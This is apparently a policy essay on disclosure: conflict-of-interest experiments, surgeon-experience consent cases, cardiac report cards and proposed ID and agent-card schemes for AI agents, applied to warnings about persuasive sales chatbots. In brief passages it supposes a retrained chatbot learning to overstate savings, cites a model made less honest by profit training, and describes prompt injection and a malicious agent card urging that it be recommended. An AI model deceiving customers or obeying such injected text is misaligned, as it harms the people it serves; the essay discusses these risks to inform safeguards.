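The brokers in the mortgage test existed only on paper, so they could not react to the disclosure as real advisers can. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what advisers do once they know the client has been warned. The full results are in Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title.

The experiment had 147 students and six jars of coins, and each round went as follows:

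1. An adviser examines a jar closely, knowing that it holds between $10 and $30, and writes down a suggested value for someone else, the estimator.
2. The estimator reads the suggestion, sees the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and writes an estimate.
3. The estimator can earn up to $5, and earns more the closer the estimate is to the truth.
4. The adviser's pay depends on the group. Some advisers earn more when the estimate is accurate. Others have a conflict of interest, because they earn more the further the estimate is above the true value, up to $5.50.
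5. The adviser privately records an honest guess, for a small bonus if it is close.

In one of the two groups with a conflict of interest, the estimator saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money. Estimators in the other group did not get this information.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
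|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers who knew their conflict of interest was disclosed raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators became warier and set their own estimates about $2.50 further from the suggestions, but that was too little to cancel the extra exaggeration.

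The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the table shows that the average estimate from estimators who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to push their estimates towards the true value. Estimators who knew about the conflict still earned less because their individual estimates were further off, some too high and some too low. The drop in their pay narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

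Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses, whose prices participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same estimator throughout and wrote the disclosure out by hand. Advisers with a conflict privately valued the houses at about $204,000, but suggested $236,000 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice had risen by $19,000. Estimators' pay fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

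Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour, and these experiments can't distinguish between them. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it, which Cain calls strategic exaggeration. Or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

On the client's side, the likely cause is anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates toward it even when they know it is unreliable. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. It shifted their answers about as much as it shifted those of students who thought it was random.

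### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

The advisers in the jar and house experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure works quite differently when advisers can avoid it. Their advisers knew how many dots on a large grid were filled in and advised someone who could see only a small corner of it.

When every adviser profited from overestimates, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a reward for accuracy and a larger reward for a big overestimate. With disclosure, the share of advisers who chose the larger reward fell from 63% to 33%, and the share of clients whose answers were accurate rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who chose the accuracy reward gave ethical reasons, although they were anonymous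 to their clients.

In a third experiment, with 248 advisers, voluntary disclosure worked almost as well as compulsory disclosure. The clients learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, but a customer looking at an ordinary web page would not.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. A federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors barely changed the average payment, but the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts. Some doctors apparently preferred to have nothing to disclose, while others accepted the publicity and took more.

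Like an adviser with a choice, the phone company could instruct its chatbot to recommend the cheapest plan that suits each customer, and then advertise that policy. Its managers would make that decision, so the notice could influence them whatever the model does.

### Advice that people distrust and follow anyway

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosure could lower clients' trust in the advice but increase the pressure to follow it. If a financial adviser tells a client that she earns a bonus on a certain fund, a client who turns the fund down is knowingly denying her the bonus in person. The pressure eased when the information came from someone other than the adviser, when clients could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

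Clients may also fear that turning down advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports this fear in four experiments, mostly about medical advice.

Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought about what the disclosure meant. Strength notices could likewise make an AI seem more expert and more persuasive.

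A second opinion from someone without a conflict seems to help clients most. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) identified one remedy for people discounting biased advice too little, which was to show them unbiased advice alongside it. Robertson (2011) found that having an unbiased adviser improved people's performance more than anything else in his experiment, but that they were poor judges of when they needed one. The phone company's customers might therefore gain more from seeing an independent comparison service's recommendation next to the chatbot's than from any description of the chatbot.

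### The general case against mandated disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should mostly give up disclosure. They make this argument in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*.

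They argue that a disclosure helps only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and use it, and that one of these steps nearly always fails. Their examples range from loan papers to the consent forms that many patients don't understand. They think redesigning forms won't fix the problem because there are too many of them. Someone who could master one mortgage disclosure has no time to master the ones for every app, insurance policy and warranty. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the government little and offends few people, and they may then feel excused from passing a stronger rule. Companies do pay, though, and a typical lender in the CFPB's survey put the one-off cost of adopting the new mortgage forms at about $146 per loan made in 2015.

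George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman replied to this kind of pessimism in a 2014 review, *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*. They accept that people pay limited attention and often misjudge what they read, but argue that disclosures work better when they are simple, standardised and vivid, or when they compare a person with others. They also argue that a disclosure often changes the companies that make it more than the people who receive it. Disclosures can also help through intermediaries such as comparison sites, which can use figures that hardly any customer would look up.

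The mortgage tests support the reply on design, because a new layout raised scores by 17 to 19 points. They don't address the objection about quantity, since the participants had come to a test session to study a few forms. The dots experiment is harder for Ben-Shahar and Schneider to explain away. Many of its advisers turned down the conflict of interest before their clients had read anything, so the benefit depended more on advisers caring how they would look than on clients reading carefully. The doctors who took larger payments suggest that not everyone cares how they look.

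The worry that people see too many notices is another reason to show AI notices only on chatbots instructed to persuade. Notices could also take the place of stronger rules, although New York's price notice did not stop legislators from voting for a ban.

### A chatbot whose customers have had a warning

Anchoring requires only that a person see a number, so a chatbot's inflated estimate should raise customers' own estimates much as a human adviser's does. Whether the other effects also occur with chatbots depends on what causes them.

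The pressure to comply is probably weaker with a machine. Refusing a chatbot doesn't cost it a bonus or hurt its feelings, and a customer at home decides in private. The closest direct evidence fits this: in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions became more willing to disagree with it. However, they had only just started using the chatbot, and it asked only for their opinion. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year might find it much harder to turn down a paid upgrade.

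Moral licensing as Cain describes it requires an adviser who would otherwise feel guilty. A language model might imitate the pattern because it learned from human writing, but none of the chatbot experiments described so far tested for it. A more obvious place to look for moral licensing is among the people who write the chatbot's instructions, since a sales manager who knows that every customer sees a warning may feel free to tell the chatbot to sell more aggressively.

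Strategic exaggeration doesn't require guilt or a plan. Suppose the phone company starts displaying the £40 notice on 1 May, and sales fall because customers are warier. In June, it retrains the chatbot on May's conversations and rewards the kinds of reply that still led to a sale. If wary customers signed mainly when the chatbot overstated how much they would save, the new version will overstate it more often, even though nobody at the company chose this. Nobody has shown this happening in response to a notice, but researchers have found related effects. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by having a second model pick the most promising replies, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a model for profit made it less honest.

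The warning experiments could not have detected such a reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about who had seen a notice, and nobody retrained it between conversations. Their result therefore shows how people respond to a warning when the persuader does not adapt, which is the part of the coin-jar findings that favours disclosure.

Researchers could cheaply test whether disclosure changes an AI adviser's suggestions by repeating the house-price experiment with an AI instructed to get high estimates. They would tell the AI in half the conversations that the client knows about its aim, then compare its suggestions with those in the other half. To study slower changes, a regulator could send the same scripted customers to the phone company's chatbot in April and again in July, and check whether its claims about savings had grown.

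## Telling patients how experienced their surgeon is

An adviser who discloses a commission reveals which way the advice may be biased, but not how good it is. Disclosure in medicine has gone further. Some American courts have treated a surgeon's inexperience as something a patient may need to know before an operation, and New York has published death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s. Those death rates are the closest older equivalent of a notice of an AI's strength.

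### What a reasonable patient would want to know

Informed consent is the rule that a doctor may treat a patient only if she agrees and knows enough to make a real decision. Courts used to judge how much a doctor had to tell a patient largely by what other doctors would have disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit instead based the standard on what the patient needed to know. The patient, a 19-year-old with back pain, had agreed to spinal surgery without asking about the risks, and he blamed the operation for the permanent disabilities he suffered afterwards. His mother had been told only that the surgery was no more serious than any other operation, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's case summary, *Canterbury v Spence*.

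The court held that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

The UK Supreme Court adopted much the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician's policy was not to mention this risk, because she believed that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean section, against their best interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court ruled that the obstetrician should have discussed both the risk and the option of a caesarean.

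The court also counted a risk as material if the doctor knew, or should have known, that the particular patient would care about it. In an Australian case the court drew on, a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of going blind in the other.

The UK Supreme Court added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on how bad the harm would be, what the treatment offers and what else is available. A law that required strength notices only above a fixed persuasion effect would not account for these factors. A chatbot that persuades a few customers to buy a more expensive phone case matters less than one that persuades the same number to cash in a pension.

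The judges saw little point in making disclosure depend on the patient's questions, since patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. If a chatbot had to describe its abilities only when asked, the users who know least about AI would likewise stay uninformed.

### A 2% risk that may have been nearer 30%

The fullest argument for disclosing a professional's skill is in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996). Donna Johnson had an aneurysm, a bulging artery, at the back of her brain. Her surgeon, Richard Kokemoor, recommended an operation to clip it. When she asked about his experience, he said, according to her side, that he had done it "dozens" of times. He had operated on aneurysms in that position twice, and never on a large one like hers. He clipped the aneurysm successfully, but the operation left her unable to walk and with impaired vision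 and speech.

The trial heard several estimates of the risk of death or serious impairment.

| Source of the estimate | Risk |
|---|---|
| What Kokemoor told Johnson | 2% |
| Kokemoor's expert witnesses | 5% to 10% |
| Results of one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons | 10.7% |
| Medical literature Kokemoor had reviewed | About 15% |
| Johnson's expert, for a surgeon with Kokemoor's experience | 20% to 30% |

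Kokemoor defended the 2% as the average for all aneurysms, including the easier ones at the front of the brain. He claimed to have told Johnson that her own risk was higher, though he couldn't say by how much. He had also told her that an untreated aneurysm had a 2% chance of rupturing each year. On those figures, surgery looked about as risky as waiting one year, whereas a surgical risk of 25% would have been comparable to waiting more than a decade.

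The jury found that Kokemoor had not adequately informed Johnson and that a reasonable person who knew the facts would have refused surgery by him. On appeal, the court rejected his argument that consent law covers the risks of a treatment, not of a particular doctor. It reasoned that if an operation goes badly for 10% of patients in general but 40% of an inexperienced surgeon's patients, the 10% figure is almost meaningless to someone about to have surgery with that surgeon. The court held that the jury had been entitled to hear about his experience, other surgeons' results, and the option of going to a better-equipped centre such as the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away.

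Kokemoor replied that Johnson knew she could go elsewhere. The court called this true but beside the point, because Kokemoor had given her the impression that the operation was routine and that it made no difference who did it. The same answer applies to a company that defends its chatbot by pointing out that customers can shop around, because they have less reason to if they think every chatbot is equally good at selling.

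The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited its ruling, cautioning that doctors would not always have to give comparative statistics. In this case, Kokemoor had chosen to describe the risk in numbers, so Johnson could use other numbers to show that his were misleading. Her operation was also among the hardest in neurosurgery, where a surgeon's experience makes an unusually large difference.

Wisconsin's legislature later changed the law that the decision relied on. Since 15 December 2013, the state has required doctors to disclose only what a reasonable physician in a similar specialty would know and disclose (Karls-Ruplinger, 2014, *Duty of Physicians to Inform Patients*). This standard may still protect a patient who asks directly, since Kokemoor's own experts testified that they would answer such a question.

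### Why other courts refused

Robert Lukson learned to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery in a two-day class, where he practised on three pigs. When Rosetta Whiteside agreed to the procedure, he had never performed it on a person. He had performed it twice by the time he operated on her and damaged her bile duct. A jury found that he had not been negligent but should have told her about his inexperience. The trial judge overturned the second finding, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the judge's decision in *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997).

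The court kept to the traditional view that material facts are facts about the treatment. It noted that a broader view could in theory extend to a doctor's finances and even medical school grades. This is a fair worry about where to stop, but a surgeon's inexperience with the planned operation seems far more relevant to the patient's decision than medical school grades. In another Washington case, a court later declined to rule that inexperience is never material.

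In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent even if the patient asks about it. Cloma Duttry claimed that her surgeon had told her he performed the operation about once a month, when he had done it nine times in five years. The majority reasoned that the test for informed consent is based on a reasonable patient, so the result can't depend on how inquisitive the actual patient was. It added that a patient whose doctor lies can sue for misrepresentation instead. The dissenting judge could not see how someone misled about her surgeon's experience had given informed consent.

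Pennsylvania's legislature soon changed the rule by making doctors liable for knowingly misrepresenting their training or experience. FindLaw's *Health Law Legislation* describes the law as expanding informed consent. It addresses Duttry's complaint but doesn't require surgeons to disclose their experience. H.R. 7757's clause on chatbots that pose as doctors has the same gap.

The case against disclosing surgeons' statistics is stronger than the case against disclosing their experience. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Alan Andersen v. Sohit Khanna and Iowa Heart Center* (2018), a heart surgeon who had neither performed nor trained in a very difficult procedure argued that there is no standard way to gather surgeons' results or present them to patients. The court replied that the dispute was only about whether he had done the procedure before, which needs no such standard. It held that experience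 can be material and left the question to a jury. A dissenting opinion objected that patients should recover damages only when a specific risk the doctor concealed occurs.

In 2005, a Michigan court rejected a duty for doctors to disclose their personal success rates, partly because such a duty would encourage them to take only low-risk patients. New York had by then been publishing such rates for more than a decade.

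### Death rates with names attached

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries, in December 1990. Rates for named surgeons followed soon afterwards, and Pennsylvania published its own from November 1992, as Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) recount in *Is More Information Better?*

Raw death rates would make surgeons who accept the sickest patients look worse, so the states use risk adjustment. A statistical model uses facts such as age and heart function to estimate each patient's chance of dying. Adding these chances together gives the number of deaths expected for an average surgeon with the same patients. The adjusted rate is the actual number of deaths divided by the expected number, then multiplied by the state's average death rate.

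Two hypothetical surgeons have each done 200 operations in a state where 2% of bypass patients die. Under the model, low-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying and high-risk patients have a 6% chance.

| | Dr Novak | Dr Osei |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 180 | 80 |
| High-risk patients | 20 | 120 |
| Expected deaths | 1.8 + 1.2 = 3 | 0.8 + 7.2 = 8 |
| Actual deaths | 4 | 6 |
| Raw death rate | 2.0% | 3.0% |
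| Adjusted death rate | 4 ÷ 3 × 2% = 2.7% | 6 ÷ 8 × 2% = 1.5% |

Novak looks better on the raw figures and worse after adjustment. But the model uses only the data the hospital records. Suppose that 20 of Osei's high-risk patients were frailer than their records showed, with a true risk of 15% rather than 6%, and that three of them died. If she had turned all 20 away, she would have had three deaths against 6.8 expected, and her adjusted rate would have fallen to 0.9% without any improvement in her surgery.

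Chance also makes surgeons' death rates hard to interpret, because few bypass patients die. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives an average adjusted death rate of 1.68% for 614 heart surgeons in five states. If each surgeon did 100 operations, about 9% of those with exactly average risk would have four or more deaths by chance, and about 15% of those with twice that risk would have one death or none. According to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Pennsylvania scores surgeons with as few as 30 operations. It sensibly reports only whether deaths were higher than expected, as expected or lower.

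A sales chatbot avoids both difficulties. It may hold more conversations in a day than a surgeon performs operations in a career. Testers can also assign people to it at random, as in the persuasion experiments, whereas nobody could ethically assign patients at random to surgeons of doubtful skill.

Patients have no obvious substitute for the official figures. The 614 surgeons averaged 4.4 out of 5 on rating websites, but these ratings did not correlate significantly with their patients' death rates.

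### Few patients looked

Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed 474 people who had recently had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, and published the results in 1998. Only 12% had known about the state's guide to death rates before their operation. Fewer than 1% reported that ratings had a moderate or major effect on their choice, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The researchers concluded that publication had "virtually no direct impact" on which hospital or surgeon patients selected, as quoted in Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?*

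Yet 58% of the patients told Schneider and Epstein that they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. By their own account, the information was material to most of them, but it was in a booklet that their doctors hadn't shown them. According to MDedge, even Bill Clinton, who had bypass surgery in New York in 2004, probably ended up at his hospital largely because the hospital that first saw him usually referred patients there.

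Referring doctors could have used the ratings on their patients' behalf, but only 38% of New York cardiologists in one survey said the reports affected their recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Brown, Epstein and Schneider surveyed the state's cardiologists again in 2011 for *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (2013). *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* reports that, after two decades of publication, the cardiologists said they did not discuss the scores with patients.

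Even so, *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010) found that Pennsylvania surgeons with poor ratings or none performed fewer operations after the reports came out. A few patients, doctors or insurers who follow the ratings may be enough to cause this drop. The result is better than the patient survey alone would suggest, but a patient who never hears of the ratings may still end up with the surgeon that others avoided. In a study the Commonwealth Fund describes, patients with little education, particularly Black patients, were more likely than others to have lower-quality surgeons.

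### Fewer deaths, and fewer of the sickest patients

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The timing fits the report cards, but William Ghali and colleagues found a comparable decline in Massachusetts, which did not publish such figures.

*The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999 and gives better evidence that publication changed them. Hospitals rated as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to competitors, and their adjusted death rates later fell. Much of the benefit may have come from how the people being rated responded rather than from how readers used the ratings, as with the advisers who turned down a conflict of interest once they had to disclose it.

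Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning people away, as Osei could have. In a survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Another survey asked New York surgeons to compare a high-risk bypass patient with an equally high-risk patient who needed a torn aorta repaired, an operation for which the state published no results. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. In a similar survey of New York doctors who open blocked arteries without surgery, about 79% agreed that publishing results influenced whether they treated critically ill patients (American Medical News, 2005).

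These are doctors' accounts of their own behaviour, and some may have exaggerated to discredit a policy they disliked. Dranove and colleagues studied what happened to patients, using records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Their working paper, which became a journal article in 2003, compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after those states published report cards with the change in other states over the same period.

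The study's most important design choice was to follow everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A study of bypass patients alone would have missed anyone a surgeon refused, whereas surgeons have little influence over who has a heart attack.

One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But bypass surgery also shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. According to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, the average death rate in the two states rose by about 0.45 percentage points, though the evidence was statistically marginal.

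Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run. Their data end in 1994, while Cutler and colleagues followed New York hospitals for another five years, so the report cards could have harmed some patients at first and made hospitals safer later. Even so, the Michigan judges had good reason for their fear about low-risk patients.

A company with a published outcome figure could select its customers in the same way, for example by sending confused or elderly callers straight to human staff. The random test behind a strength notice is harder to distort because the tester chooses the participants.

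### Asking patients to say it back

A surgeon's figures don't help patients who don't understand them, and many patients don't understand what they have consented to. In a 2009 review, Matthew Falagas and colleagues found that patients adequately understood the information overall in only 6 of 21 studies of surgery, and the risks in only 5 of 14.

In 2020 Johanna Glaser and colleagues reviewed attempts to do better, counting how often each method significantly improved understanding.

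| Method | Share of attempts that improved understanding |
|---|---|
| Written information | 43% |
| Audio or video | 56% |
| Several methods together | 67% |
| Interactive digital material | 85% |
| Discussion in which patients answer questions or repeat the information in their own words | 100% |

The last row means that every attempt did better than its comparison, not that every patient understood. The gain can be small. In a trial of 575 patients led by Aaron Fink at seven hospitals for American veterans, patients whose doctors asked them to repeat the information scored about 71% on a test of understanding, compared with 68% for the others.

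Most AI notices are written information, the weakest method in the table. A chatbot could easily do more by asking "Whose interests does this assistant serve?" and correcting a wrong answer before the sale begins. The regulator would have to set the wording of both the question and the correction, since a system trained to sell might otherwise learn to explain the warning away. Answering a question before every chat would be tiresome, so this makes more sense for major decisions, such as a pension transfer, than for small purchases, such as a phone case.

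### What patients hear about medical AI

The rules on AI in medicine mostly require less disclosure than Johnson's lawyers demanded of her surgeon. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. A message needs no disclaimer if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

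A patient who asks about chest pain learns from this notice that a machine wrote the reply and whom to call instead, but not how often the machine mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has similarly required healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, but not how well the AI performs.

Information about performance has gone to doctors rather than patients. A federal rule adopted in 2024 required makers of certified health-record software to show clinicians how certain predictive tools had been tested, including measures of accuracy and fairness. The rule did not require anyone to pass this information on to patients, and in December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement to show it to clinicians.

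*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, a 2025 article by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, considers what patients should be told. It cites surveys in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and 63% strongly wanted to be notified of its use. Under the Canterbury test, those responses make the use of AI look material. But doctors already rely on many tools without mentioning them, such as software that reads heart tracings, and a notice for each would make the important notices easy to miss. Mello and colleagues would decide what to disclose based on how much physical harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. Some uses would then require consent, some notification and others neither.

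Their second criterion would improve most of the notices in this field, including commercial ones. But their proposal mainly settles when to tell patients that AI is involved. The reasoning in *Kokemoor* also raises the question of how well the tool works where the patient is being treated. A developer's general figure can be as misleading as Kokemoor's 2%. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and performed substantially worse than its developer had reported.

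A more useful notice might read, "At this hospital, radiologists using this AI missed 4 in 100 cancers last year, compared with 6 in 100 without it." These figures are invented. A hospital publishing real ones would again need risk adjustment, in case one group of scans was harder to read than the other.

### A doctor is supposed to be on the patient's side

Informed consent grew out of the relationship between doctor and patient, in which the doctor must act in the patient's interests and needs permission before touching her body. A company selling phone contracts generally must not deceive its customers, but it doesn't have to tell them how good its sales staff are. A court would therefore have little basis for applying the materiality test to a sales chatbot unless legislators first created a duty to disclose.

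Customers arguably need the information more than patients do, because nobody in the conversation is looking after them. Montgomery's obstetrician did not disclose a risk because she thought she knew what was best for her patient, and the court still ruled against her. A company that hides its chatbot's persuasiveness to protect its sales has a weaker excuse. Doctors can have conflicting interests too, and California's highest court held in 1990 that a doctor must disclose a research interest that could affect his judgement.

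A surgeon and her patient want the same result, so a low death rate shows both that she is skilled and that her patients do well, and a patient can rightly read it as a recommendation. A sales chatbot serves the seller, so a high sales figure doesn't show that its customers do well. A customer used to surgeons' ratings could easily mistake that figure for a recommendation.

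## Capability information that one AI agent could read about another

People who misread a strength figure, or never see it, could have their own AI agent read it for them. The agent can check a seller's figures before every purchase, even when a person would have started ignoring the notices. For this to work, the seller's agent must supply the figures in a machine-readable form, with some assurance that they are accurate. Since 2024, researchers have proposed ways to do both. Agent protocols and identity schemes have adopted parts of these proposals, but none of those described here has a field for how well an agent negotiates or persuades.

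### An ID for one running system

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of AI systems. An instance is roughly one chat session, with its own user and history. The ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

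An ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any information that might help someone deal with the instance.

| Kind of attribute | Examples |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Past incidents |
| Properties | Evaluation results, or the developer's report on the system (a system card) |
| Context | The standing instructions (system prompt) and stored memory |
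| Relationships | Other instances that it created, or that created it |

An ID could therefore hold most of the notices a customer might want. The evaluation results could include a strength figure, and the system prompt would show what the seller wants the agent to achieve. But the basic version that Chan and colleagues suggest for companies contains only a system card, an incident database and links to related instances.

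Anyone dealing with the instance would receive its ID directly. A person could open it from an icon in the chat window, while a website or another agent would get it as data attached to each request. Auditors and regulators could obtain it later from records. Some attributes would be visible only to certain readers. For example, the user's identity might be available only to public authorities.

The system prompt is harder to disclose because it can contain a user's private details alongside something the other side needs to know, such as an instruction to ignore safety rules. A sales agent's prompt might also include the lowest price the company will accept, which the company wouldn't want a buyer to see. An auditor could instead read the prompt and sign a narrower statement, such as "This agent has no instruction to invent competing buyers."

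Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an ID could deceive its reader. The examples here are invented.

| Threat | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An attacker changes the figures on their way to the buyer | The encrypted connections that websites already use |
| Forged ID | A seller writes a flattering ID and attributes it to a testing lab | A digital signature that only the lab can produce |
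| Real ID on another system | A seller attaches a mild agent's ID to a more aggressive one | A cryptographic link between the ID and the system's output |

A seller who has to publish a strength figure would be most tempted to cheat by attaching a weak agent's real ID to a strong agent, which would let the strong agent pass for the weak one. Linking the ID to the agent's output helps prevent this only if the seller doesn't control the software that creates the link. Otherwise the seller could link the weak agent's ID to the strong agent's messages.

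A genuine ID can also contain wrong information. The proposal mostly sets accuracy aside, though it suggests regular audits. It notes that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

### From agent cards to certificates

Earlier in 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues used the name "agent card" in *Visibility into AI Agents* for the information attached to an agent's identifier. The card could include evaluation results, tools, the people responsible for the agent and the goals its user had given it. Listing the goals would in effect notify other machines of the agent's intent. They wanted fuller cards only for riskier activities, because collecting more information intrudes more on users.

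*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes the closest version of a strength notice, a certificate that could state an agent's capabilities, including any gains from post-training. The reason given is security, since a stronger agent may be better at prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the agent reading it obeys them. A user might therefore want her agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself.

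That rule would stop most trade if everyone adopted it, because each agent would have to be at least as strong as the other, and only exact equals could trade. It also assumes a single ranking of agents, which the negotiation studies cast doubt on. A buyer's agent would do better to treat the strength of the seller's agent as one factor in its decision.

### What the cards contain now

The agent card is now part of a working standard, the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025. A company publishes its agent's card at a standard web address, and other companies' agents read it when deciding whether to send that agent work. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), version 1.0 has 14 fields, including a name, a description, a list of skills, log-in methods and an optional signature, but no field for test results.

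The "capabilities" field in an agent card covers technical features such as push notifications, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. The guide describes the examples under "skills" as "closer to product copy than to documentation". A shorter card in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has only the name, description, connection details, version and skills.

The protocol's principle of "opaque execution" explains some of these gaps. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. A strength figure would be compatible with this principle, because a tester can measure the prices an agent gets without seeing any of these.

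A company can still put a performance claim in the card's free-text description. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein with "94.7% accuracy" that "should be the top recommendation". The researchers count unsupported performance figures as a way of manipulating the reader, so an honest seller who put a real test result in the description might look dishonest. Signing the card wouldn't solve this, because a signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't show that its contents are true.

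Several research proposals would add some checking. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), an agent's "trust card" includes a trust level and its registration status. *InterSAGE* (2026) would require a signed credential for every capability an agent advertises. *TessIndex* (2026) would list an agent as "Verified" only after it performed a sample task in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software ran there. Passing would show that the agent can do a type of job, but not necessarily how well, since a sales agent could presumably pass by completing a sale at any price.

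A sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026) comes closest to a strength notice. It lists an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a general test of agents, along with separate scores for skills such as planning and using a web shop, and links to a full report. If a lab replaced AgentBench with a bargaining test, the same format could give a buyer the bargaining score they need.

Standards bodies are still working on more basic questions. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper from a US government cybersecurity centre, asked in February what information is essential to an agent's identity. Identifying agents was still a recurring challenge at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force in San Francisco late in the year, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

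### What deployed agents reveal

Many agents on the market don't clearly disclose even that they are AIs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as it stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that the agent is an AI.

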